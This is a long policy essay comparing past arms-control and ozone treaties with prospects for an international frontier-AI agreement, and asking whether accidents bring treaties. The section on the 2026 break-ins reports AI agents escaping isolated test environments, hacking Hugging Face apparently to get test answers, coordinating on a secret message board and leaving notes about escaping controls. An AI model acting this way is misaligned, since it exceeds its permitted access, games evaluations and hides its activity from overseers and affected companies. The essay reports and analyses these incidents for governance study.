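It therefore seems too early to call international governance dead, though Leicht has good reason to doubt that a well-designed proposal would be enough to make it work. The two sides would agree on much of the work, because a country that wants a framework convention and one that expects only emergency deals both need draft rules on incident reports, tests that foreign experts accept, and officials who know whom to call. Britain and Singapore can prepare all of these without American or Chinese consent, but they would need it to apply the rules to the companies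 that worry them most.

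## How did earlier dangerous technologies come under international rules?

Countries that lead in a dangerous technology have sometimes agreed to limit it. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. That offer failed, but the leading powers later accepted treaties on the spread of nuclear weapons, on biological weapons and on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The United States and Russia still refuse a treaty on autonomous weapons.

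### The Baruch Plan

In July 1944, a year before the first atomic test, the physicist Niels Bohr warned President Franklin Roosevelt that only international control could prevent a future arms race. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how this idea became official American policy within two years. World War II had just ended, and many people expected the next war to destroy whole cities. Governments were founding new institutions such as the UN, and scientists who had built the bomb were campaigning for international control.

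A group of consultants that included Robert Oppenheimer wrote the most detailed proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Plan, in March 1946. They thought inspections would not be enough, so they proposed that a UN authority own the world's uranium mines and carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb, while countries ran power stations on fuel it supplied. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that none would have a large advantage if the scheme collapsed. The plan also relied on "denaturing", or treating fuel so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it, but this never worked as its designers hoped.

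Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the official version of the plan to the UN on 14 June 1946. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he told the delegates (Williams, 2005). Baruch had made the plan tougher. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment, which might include atomic attack. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only its uranium and its scientific progress to bargain with, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue.

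Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect and punish violators under their own laws, and the veto would remain. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended the plan.

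Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call its failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and would not accept foreign inspectors. Many American officials thought their monopoly gave them diplomatic power and made up for their small army in Europe. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

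American officials also overestimated their lead. A military plan from January 1946 assumed the country had 196 bombs when it had about seven. General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked enough good uranium to catch up soon, but it tested a bomb in August 1949. Scott Bessent's belief that Chinese chip makers are many years behind is a similar judgement, and American willingness to bargain over AI may depend on it.

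### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

An arms race followed, as Bohr had predicted. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the number of American and Soviet warheads grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Britain, France and China had tested bombs by 1964. Diplomats turned to the smaller aim of stopping more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, campaigned at the UN from 1958 to 1961 for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* describes the main obstacle as American plans to share nuclear weapons with NATO allies, including through a jointly crewed nuclear fleet. The Soviet Union did not want West Germany to have access to such weapons. After the United States gave up the fleet in the mid-1960s, the superpowers wanted much the same treaty. They submitted identical drafts on 24 August 1967,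 according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. The General Assembly endorsed the text the following June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and states began signing it on 1 July 1968.

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the five countries that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons. They promised not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Everyone else promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty came into force in 1970 with 46 members. China and France joined only in 1992, according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* now counts 191 states that have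 joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. American and Soviet protection of their allies is probably part of the reason there are fewer than he feared, since a country under a superpower's protection had less need for its own bomb.

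The superpowers agreed to a rule that mostly restricted other countries. The closest equivalent for AI would be a treaty in which the United States and China kept building frontier models and stopped everyone else from doing so. Both might like such a treaty, but it would not make anyone safer from an American or Chinese model that escaped human control. Aiken's campaign is more encouraging for countries such as Norway and Singapore because a small state put the subject on the agenda, although it then had to wait until the superpowers wanted a treaty.

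### A ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would also help poorer enemies more than it helped a superpower. Scientists had pressed for a change of policy, and about 5,000 of them petitioned the White House in 1967.

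Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea in March 1971. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force three years later. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

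The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Some Soviet scientists later said they had never believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons and had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

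In the 1990s, governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001 because it thought inspectors would miss violators while exposing the secrets of its biodefence laboratories and drug companies. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has some value, since no government now openly claims a right to biological weapons. But it was easy to agree because American leaders thought they were giving up little, and it did not restrain the Soviet Union, which valued these weapons most. Governments could also quickly sign Dario Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make such weapons, but without checks they would again learn of a violation only from a defector or an accident.

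### Why the ozone treaty worked

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The industry disputed this for years, but the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty that promoted research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

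Governments began negotiating limits on CFCs in December 1986 and had agreed on the Montreal Protocol by September 1987. It required richer members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the research flights that largely settled the question were still under way that month. This shows that governments can accept binding limits before the science is complete. They started with a partial cut and tightened it from 1990 as the evidence improved.

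Substitutes made limits on CFCs affordable. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had stopped looking for substitutes around 1980 because they would cost more than CFCs and customers had no reason to switch. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market, and it backed international limits. American producers also feared that Congress would restrict them but not their European competitors, which made a treaty more attractive to them.

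The treaty also gave other countries reasons to join. Members stopped importing CFCs, and later products containing them, from countries that stayed out, so staying out meant losing more trade as membership grew. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid for switching away from CFCs. China and India joined after governments agreed to create the fund, and eventually every UN member had joined.

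Compliance was fairly easy to check because CFCs end up in the air, where scientists can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities took action.

The American government also calculated that it would benefit from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did, mainly because fewer Americans would get skin cancer. It needed other countries to cooperate to get the full benefit, but it had little to fear from acting alone. By contrast, a government that limits frontier AI alone may lose wealth and military power to a rival. AI companies also have no obvious substitute to sell. Specialised systems, such as a model that only predicts protein shapes, could replace general-purpose models in some work, but customers pay for frontier models largely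 because they can do so many things.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in November 2012. Governments have discussed the subject since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members add separate protocols on particular weapons. António Guterres wanted binding rules by the end of 2026.

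The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a new protocol. Campaigners counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). At the conference, they recorded 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding text (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so a single objection was enough to block negotiations.

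*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed over its last two days. Austria, Brazil and five other countries had proposed to "negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, the protocol became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still mentioned negotiation, prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to all three words, and they were removed by half past three.

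The members agreed in the final text to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and to decide later whether it would be binding. The American delegation had favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could view it positively or negatively.

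The consensus rule is only part of the explanation. Under the same rule, members of the convention banned lasers designed to blind soldiers in 1995, before armies had come to rely on them. Those lasers were one weapon among many, while drones have become central to the war in Ukraine, and military value is a harder obstacle to overcome than the consensus rule. During the talks, Bessent announced Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI. The American government was willing to endorse human involvement in principle in the same week that it opposed making it law.

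Supporters could write their own treaty outside the convention, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s. But even a binding protocol would cover only how armies use AI in weapons, not how companies train frontier models.

### Which conditions went with success?

| Technology | First major warning | Treaty | Years between | Expert agreement | Military value | Producers at the time | Ease of checking | Leading state's position |
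|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1944 | 1968, on their spread | 24 | High | Very high | Five states | Moderate | US and Soviet Union wrote it and kept their weapons |
| Biological weapons | 1967 | 1972 | 5 | High | Leaders thought it low | A few states | Very hard | US had already renounced them |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1987 | 13 | Disputed, then high | Very low | A small group of chemical companies | Fairly easy | US pushed for limits |
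| Autonomous weapons | 2012 | None | 14 so far | Mixed | High and rising | Many states and companies | Very hard | US and Russia oppose binding rules |
| Frontier AI | 2023 | None | 3.5 so far | Divided on the size of the risk | High | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Hard, easier for large sites | US rejects global control; China supports UN talks but offers no limits |

Expert agreement mattered less than one might expect. The Baruch Plan failed even though scientists largely agreed about nuclear weapons in 1946, and the ozone treaty was signed before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Having few producers did not guarantee success either, since only one country was making nuclear weapons in 1946. How easily compliance could be checked seems to have affected whether a treaty worked more than whether governments signed it.

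Military value is the explanation that best fits these outcomes. Leading states gave up weapons they thought were nearly useless and chemicals they could replace. When they valued a weapon highly, they either kept it and restricted other states' access to it or refused to negotiate. Frontier AI resembles CFCs in having few producers, but governments value it in a way closer to how they once valued nuclear weapons, and it brings in far more money than either.

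Every treaty in the table had the support of the leading state, so the last column matches the outcomes perfectly. But this does little to explain the absence of an AI treaty, because it leaves open why the United States won't support one.

### Is it only a matter of time?

Three and a half years without an AI treaty is not unusual. If governments took as long as they did over biological weapons, they would sign one in 2028. At the pace of the ozone treaty they would sign in 2036, and at the pace of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in 2047. Those three treaties each took another one to three years to come into force.

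Some forecasters expect AI to change much sooner. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They use the term to mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

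Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that its models' combined test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. The public report omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the cause.

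The forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. His model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they now infer from METR's estimate. The forecast moved this far in three months and could move back, and the group openly wants a pause followed by an international agreement. But even if the forecast is eight years too early, a treaty that took as long as the ozone agreement would arrive after the event it predicts.

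Negotiators wrote the earlier treaties quickly once the leading states wanted them, so "not yet" is also a weak explanation for the lack of an AI treaty. The Soviet Union accepted a separate biological weapons treaty in March 1971, and the text was ready by December. Negotiating the limits on CFCs took about nine months, and the General Assembly endorsed the Non-Proliferation Treaty less than ten months after the superpowers submitted their drafts. Most of the delay came before negotiations, while governments were still deciding what they wanted. An AI treaty could come quickly if Washington and Beijing changed their minds, although inspectors might still lack the equipment to check compliance.

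Three and a half years after the scientists' petition on biological weapons, Nixon had already renounced them. At the same stage after Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs, American regulators were preparing to ban their use in spray cans. On AI, the federal government has moved away from regulation, since Trump revoked the order that made developers report on their largest models. This suggests that a treaty is not simply a matter of time. Waiting may also make one harder to reach. During more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons, support for a treaty grew, but so did the weapons' military value.

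### Does the nuclear model fit AI?

In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) raise two main objections to the IAEA-style agency that Altman and Guterres favoured. First, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do, while there was "no hard scientific evidence" that AI posed an existential risk. Second, nuclear weapons need rare materials that leave measurable traces, so inspectors can control the materials and detect secret work, whereas AI is mostly software that people can copy and use for countless ordinary purposes. Afina and Lewis prefer staged approval of products, as drug regulators require, and an international scientific panel like the one on climate change.

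The nuclear danger was less clear than the first objection implies. Hiroshima proved that one bomb could destroy a city, but not that a war could end humanity. Governments began negotiating over nuclear weapons decades before scientists published, in 1983, the theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks out the sun. Still, nobody in 1946 doubted that the bomb worked, whereas experts disagree about whether AI could irreversibly escape human control.

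The second objection is strong for models that anyone can download, but weaker for training the largest ones. The chips needed for that training are a physical bottleneck, though they are harder to detect than enriched uranium and have many more legitimate uses.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the nuclear case is useful, but they list other differences between it and AI. Private companies lead in AI, while governments controlled early nuclear technology. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back gains little from more bombs, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Some differences make cooperation on AI easier, though. AI research is less secret, and today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and Stalin's Soviet Union did.

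Supporters of an AI agreement answer that they can borrow parts of the nuclear model. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* compares the failed Baruch Plan with the later SALT agreements, in which the superpowers limited some of their missiles while remaining bitter rivals. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) likewise suggests that partial, targeted measures may be far more feasible than a single powerful authority. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (*Time*, 2026), Robinson and Üzümcü cite both nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments have managed before.

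The IAEA is an imperfect model for AI regulation because its compulsory inspections apply to countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency with the same powers could inspect a laboratory in Brazil, but it could inspect one in California or Hangzhou only if the American or Chinese government agreed. SALT is a better precedent for an agreement between the United States and China because it limited the two leading nuclear powers.

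### What a handful of cases can prove

Almost any account can fit the evidence, because there are six possible explanations and few cases. The ozone treaty had cheap substitutes, compliance that was easy to check, few producers and American support, so nobody can tell from this case alone which of them was essential. The cases are also not independent, because the same two superpowers negotiated the nuclear and biological treaties within a few years of each other, as their relations were improving.

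The choice of cases also affects the conclusions. Including chemical weapons would have shown that governments can agree to intrusive inspections, as they did in 1993, nearly 80 years after armies first used poison gas on a large scale. With climate change, the comparison would have shown that limits on emissions can stay weak for decades despite broad scientific agreement. People also tend to remember dangers that led to a treaty or a disaster and forget warnings that led to neither.

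The length of these delays depends on which starting date one chooses. The biological weapons treaty took 47 years rather than five if the count starts with the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of germ weapons in war. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and counting from then, the wait for an AI treaty has lasted 61 years so far.

Zaidi and Dafoe advise against relying mainly on how the Baruch Plan ended, since it is a single case and one large shock could have changed the result. They think readers can learn more from how officials formed their beliefs and responded to new information. On that approach, the most useful fact from 1946 may be that American planners overestimated their own stockpile by a factor of about 28 while their government was deciding what to offer.

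## Would a serious AI accident bring a treaty?

A common reply to this history is that governments will sign an AI treaty once something goes badly wrong. A disaster seems to make agreement more likely under certain conditions, but governments have also reached agreements without one. No biological disaster preceded the Biological Weapons Convention, and governments agreed on the Vienna Convention before they knew of the hole in the ozone layer.

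### What turns a disaster into a policy

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that draws officials' attention to a problem. As *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains, he thought a policy changes when officials notice a problem at the same time as somebody has a solution ready and the people in power want it. A disaster only makes officials notice the problem. If nobody has a workable proposal, or the government of the day dislikes it, the attention fades and little changes.

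Thomas Birkland narrowed Kingdon's loose definition of a focusing event. In his version, the event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or group, or reveals that such harm is possible, and officials and the public learn of it at about the same time. In *After Disaster*, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls them "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which will matter.

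The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act a year later. School shootings get enormous attention in the United States but seldom change the law, partly because each side rushes to promote its own account of the problem. Even new laws may not prevent a repeat. Congress passed eleven laws on Covid-19 between March and August 2020, and DeLeo and colleagues found that the laws dealt with the effects of the pandemic but did nothing to prevent another. They also cite research that single events rarely lead to change, which tends to come after experience of several.

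Most of this research is about policy within one country. A treaty on frontier AI would require American and Chinese leaders to want the same solution at the same time, and to keep wanting it while they negotiated.

### After the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The two governments came close to war while messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. Eight months later, on 20 June 1963, they agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, known as the hotline.

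The idea of a hotline predated the Cuban missile crisis. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, traces it to American disarmament proposals of 1961 and 1962. In July 1962 the Soviet Union also proposed better communications between heads of government, but only as part of a much larger disarmament programme. That December, after the crisis, the United States suggested taking up such measures separately.

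The hotline didn't limit any weapons, but it was still useful. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the United States used it to prevent the Soviet Union from misunderstanding the movements of the US fleet. The Americans had thought it unnecessary to list in advance every situation in which the leaders might use the link. The US–China incident channel of 2026 is similarly vague, but it could still be useful. However, Kennedy and Khrushchev would have known that they were in a crisis, while a government may not know that a company has lost control of an AI agent. An AI channel therefore needs rules about who must report what.

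The treaty that banned most nuclear tests owed less to Cuba, and an earlier shock made it harder to reach. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, and people around the world feared the fallout. The three governments began negotiating a complete ban in October 1958. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the governments had narrowed their differences by the spring of 1960, but relations soured after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May.

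The main dispute was over inspections, because experts could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. By the winter after the missile crisis, Khrushchev seemed open to two or three inspections a year, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. They never agreed on a number or on how inspectors would work. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

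The crisis had made both leaders more eager for a deal, but they reached one only by leaving underground tests out of the ban. Khrushchev had rejected US offers of such a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962. He changed his mind in the late spring of 1963, and in June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev admired. The final negotiations took only 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and the three governments signed on 5 August.

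Both sides had motives besides the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy hoped to stop China from getting the bomb, and the Soviet Union worried about West Germany. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China ignored it and kept testing in the atmosphere. Underground tests continued for three more decades (Arms Control Association, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). Burr and Montford argue that the treaty even helped the superpowers develop new weapons, because it made underground testing routine.

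### After Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive fallout across Europe. The Soviet government took almost three days to disclose the explosion. On 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted one convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and another on emergency help.

The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed immediately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The notification convention came into force a month later, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* now lists 136 parties. This was very fast for a treaty, and it was possible because negotiators used as their draft the guidelines on reporting accidents that the agency had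 published in 1984 with Soviet help. The agency had also published guidelines on emergency help in 1983, according to a note reprinted in *International Atomic Energy Agency* (2017).

Most governments at the meeting also had a political reason to agree. They wanted to keep nuclear power and needed to restore public confidence in it. A promise to warn neighbouring countries of an accident served that purpose and required very little of the governments that made it.

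The convention requires a government to notify affected countries "forthwith", but only if a release of radiation is likely to cross a border and affect another country's safety. A government can ask for its information to stay confidential. The convention excludes accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers promised to report those that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. The Netherlands wanted governments to report any accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, and other countries wanted the convention to cover weapons accidents. The conference referred these proposals to the agency's board for later discussion. Hans Blix, who ran the agency, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable".

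The convention might not have helped in April 1986, because a duty to report does little when the people responsible do not understand what has happened. The head of the Soviet delegation said officials were slow to report the accident because they did not grasp its scale or realise that the fallout would cross the border. By 1998 no government had needed to invoke the convention formally, according to the IAEA (1998).

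Rules on the safety of the power stations took much longer. Governments signed the Convention on Nuclear Safety in September 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it came into force in October 1996. It requires member countries to regulate their own civil nuclear plants and submit reports for other members to review. It does not refer to the agency's detailed safety standards, so it leaves a lot to each government.

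If an AI accident led to an agreement like the one after Chernobyl, governments would therefore have a legal duty to warn each other, but the agreement would not stop a company from training a dangerous model.

### The break-ins of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems, but the company did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said its models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated.

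California later sued OpenAI, and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises the complaint. About 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face thinks they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but OpenAI said its own customers' data was not affected.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations, spent six days investigating at the company. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem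 is getting harder* (2026). Researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Anthropic had similar break-ins, and an OpenAI spokesman said every major laboratory had identified the same challenge. The full number of incidents is hard to know. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

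The break-in at Hugging Face was a fairly weak focusing event by Birkland's definition. It was sudden and revealed a possible future harm, but nobody died and few outsiders lost anything. The public also learned about it in stages over six weeks. An accident can change policy only if people hear about it. People learned of the Chernobyl accident because other countries detected the radiation, but companies can keep many AI accidents secret, as the Soviet Union did for years with the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

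### How governments responded

The White House was monitoring the incident on 23 July, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026). State officials went further by telling OpenAI to preserve its records, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls. Attorneys general from 15 states had done so by 4 August, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026).

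Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reported on 10 September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry, citing recent warnings of existential risk in support. On 30 September Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue AI", which Sam Altman declined to attend. Hawley argued that developers should be liable: "if you break it, you pay for it." Although the hearing was about an American company's loss of control, senators still disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

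It was unclear whether existing American law covered the break-in. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes lawmakers and lawyers debating whether to use the federal anti-hacking law, the powers of the Federal Trade Commission (the consumer protection agency) or a new law. A campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law, seeking a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

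California's own lawsuit followed on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a whole community shares. It considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, but the state's request for an order to change the company's practices probably matters more. Such an order would apply to OpenAI and not to other developers.

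Abroad, the main steps came in this order:

| Date in 2026 | Step | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information | Questions that developers must answer, under a law from 2024 |
| 21 September | The UN's scientific panel published its brief on loss of control | A warning without recommendations |
| 21 September | Leaders of about 20 countries called for control of frontier AI | A non-binding statement |
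| 23 September | Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council | Requests for common standards and incident reports |
| 26 September | The United States and China announced an incident channel | A channel without agreed rules on what to report |
| 9 November | Six governments and ten companies launched the Paris Call | Voluntary commitments |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails" that nobody has defined |
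| 30 November | Britain announced its plan for a Manchester Compact | A proposal for principles in 2027 |

None of these steps gave the American or Chinese government a new legal duty to limit frontier AI. The international changes were mostly to language and channels of communication. The responses with legal force, in Brussels and in California, relied on laws that already existed. The EU's power to enforce its rules began in August 2026, a date set two years earlier, so the timing was partly luck.

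The break-in was only partly responsible for all of this. It prompted the UN panel's brief and helped to prompt the leaders' call, but the warnings that followed a researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September got at least as much attention, and the US–China dialogue grew out of trade talks.

Kingdon's account fits this record well. Governments had noticed the problem. The many proposals for incident reports and common tests gave them a partial solution, but they had no agreed text like the 1984 guidelines, and American and Chinese negotiators still had to define a severe loss of control. The third condition, favorable politics, was missing in Washington. Trump already knew about the break-in when he rejected international control of AI at the UN two months later.

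### Would a bigger accident do more?

A worse accident would get more attention, but there are several reasons to doubt that it would bring a treaty.

People may get used to AI accidents. *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in July it expected such attacks "to become more commonplace". If break-ins happen every month, another one may not make the news. But if change usually follows a series of events, repeated accidents could build pressure for a treaty. That seems more likely if each accident does more damage than the last, or if they all point to the same missing rule.

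A shock can also speed up an arms race. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its missile forces in the years after the Cuban crisis, even though it also signed the hotline agreement and the test ban. An AI accident has the added danger of revealing a military use, since agents that can break into a well-defended company could also be used against an enemy. A general may conclude from the same accident that the country needs both better safeguards and more of these agents.

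Disagreement about blame could also make a treaty harder to reach. OpenAI's spokesman complained that California was singling out his company for a problem that the whole industry shares (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint is convenient for OpenAI, but the right response depends on whether it is true. A lawsuit may be enough if one careless company was at fault, but every developer needs rules if current training methods tend to produce agents that carry out such hacks. And if the next accident happened in a Chinese laboratory, many American politicians would probably ask for tighter chip controls before they asked for a treaty.

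The last objection, that the accident itself could be irreversible, is the most serious for anyone worried about extinction. One of the outside investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". Governments had years to improve their rules after Chernobyl, but they would have no such chance after an irreversible loss of control. Accidents could lead to a treaty in time only if smaller ones came first and governments responded to them.

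### What would count as evidence?

It is too early to say that the events of 2026 failed to produce an agreement. The notification convention came five months after Chernobyl, and the test ban came a little over nine months after the missile crisis. The same periods, counted from OpenAI's announcement, end on 21 December 2026 and in late April 2027.

The claim would gain support if, soon after an accident, the United States or China accepted a duty it had previously refused. A legal obligation for the two countries to tell each other when a developer loses control of a model would be enough, even if it were as narrow as the notification convention. The evidence would be stronger if officials gave the accident as their reason and took the text from existing proposals. A similar agreement after a change of president would be weaker evidence, because the new president might have wanted it anyway.

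The claim would look much weaker if an AI accident killed many people and a year later governments had responded only with lawsuits, export controls and more declarations. It would also look weaker if the United States and China agreed on binding limits without a recent accident, perhaps because scientists had persuaded them or inspectors had better equipment. A new national law would be harder to interpret. If Congress made developers pay for the damage their agents cause, as Hawley wants, American companies would have a stronger reason to be careful, but China would have promised nothing.
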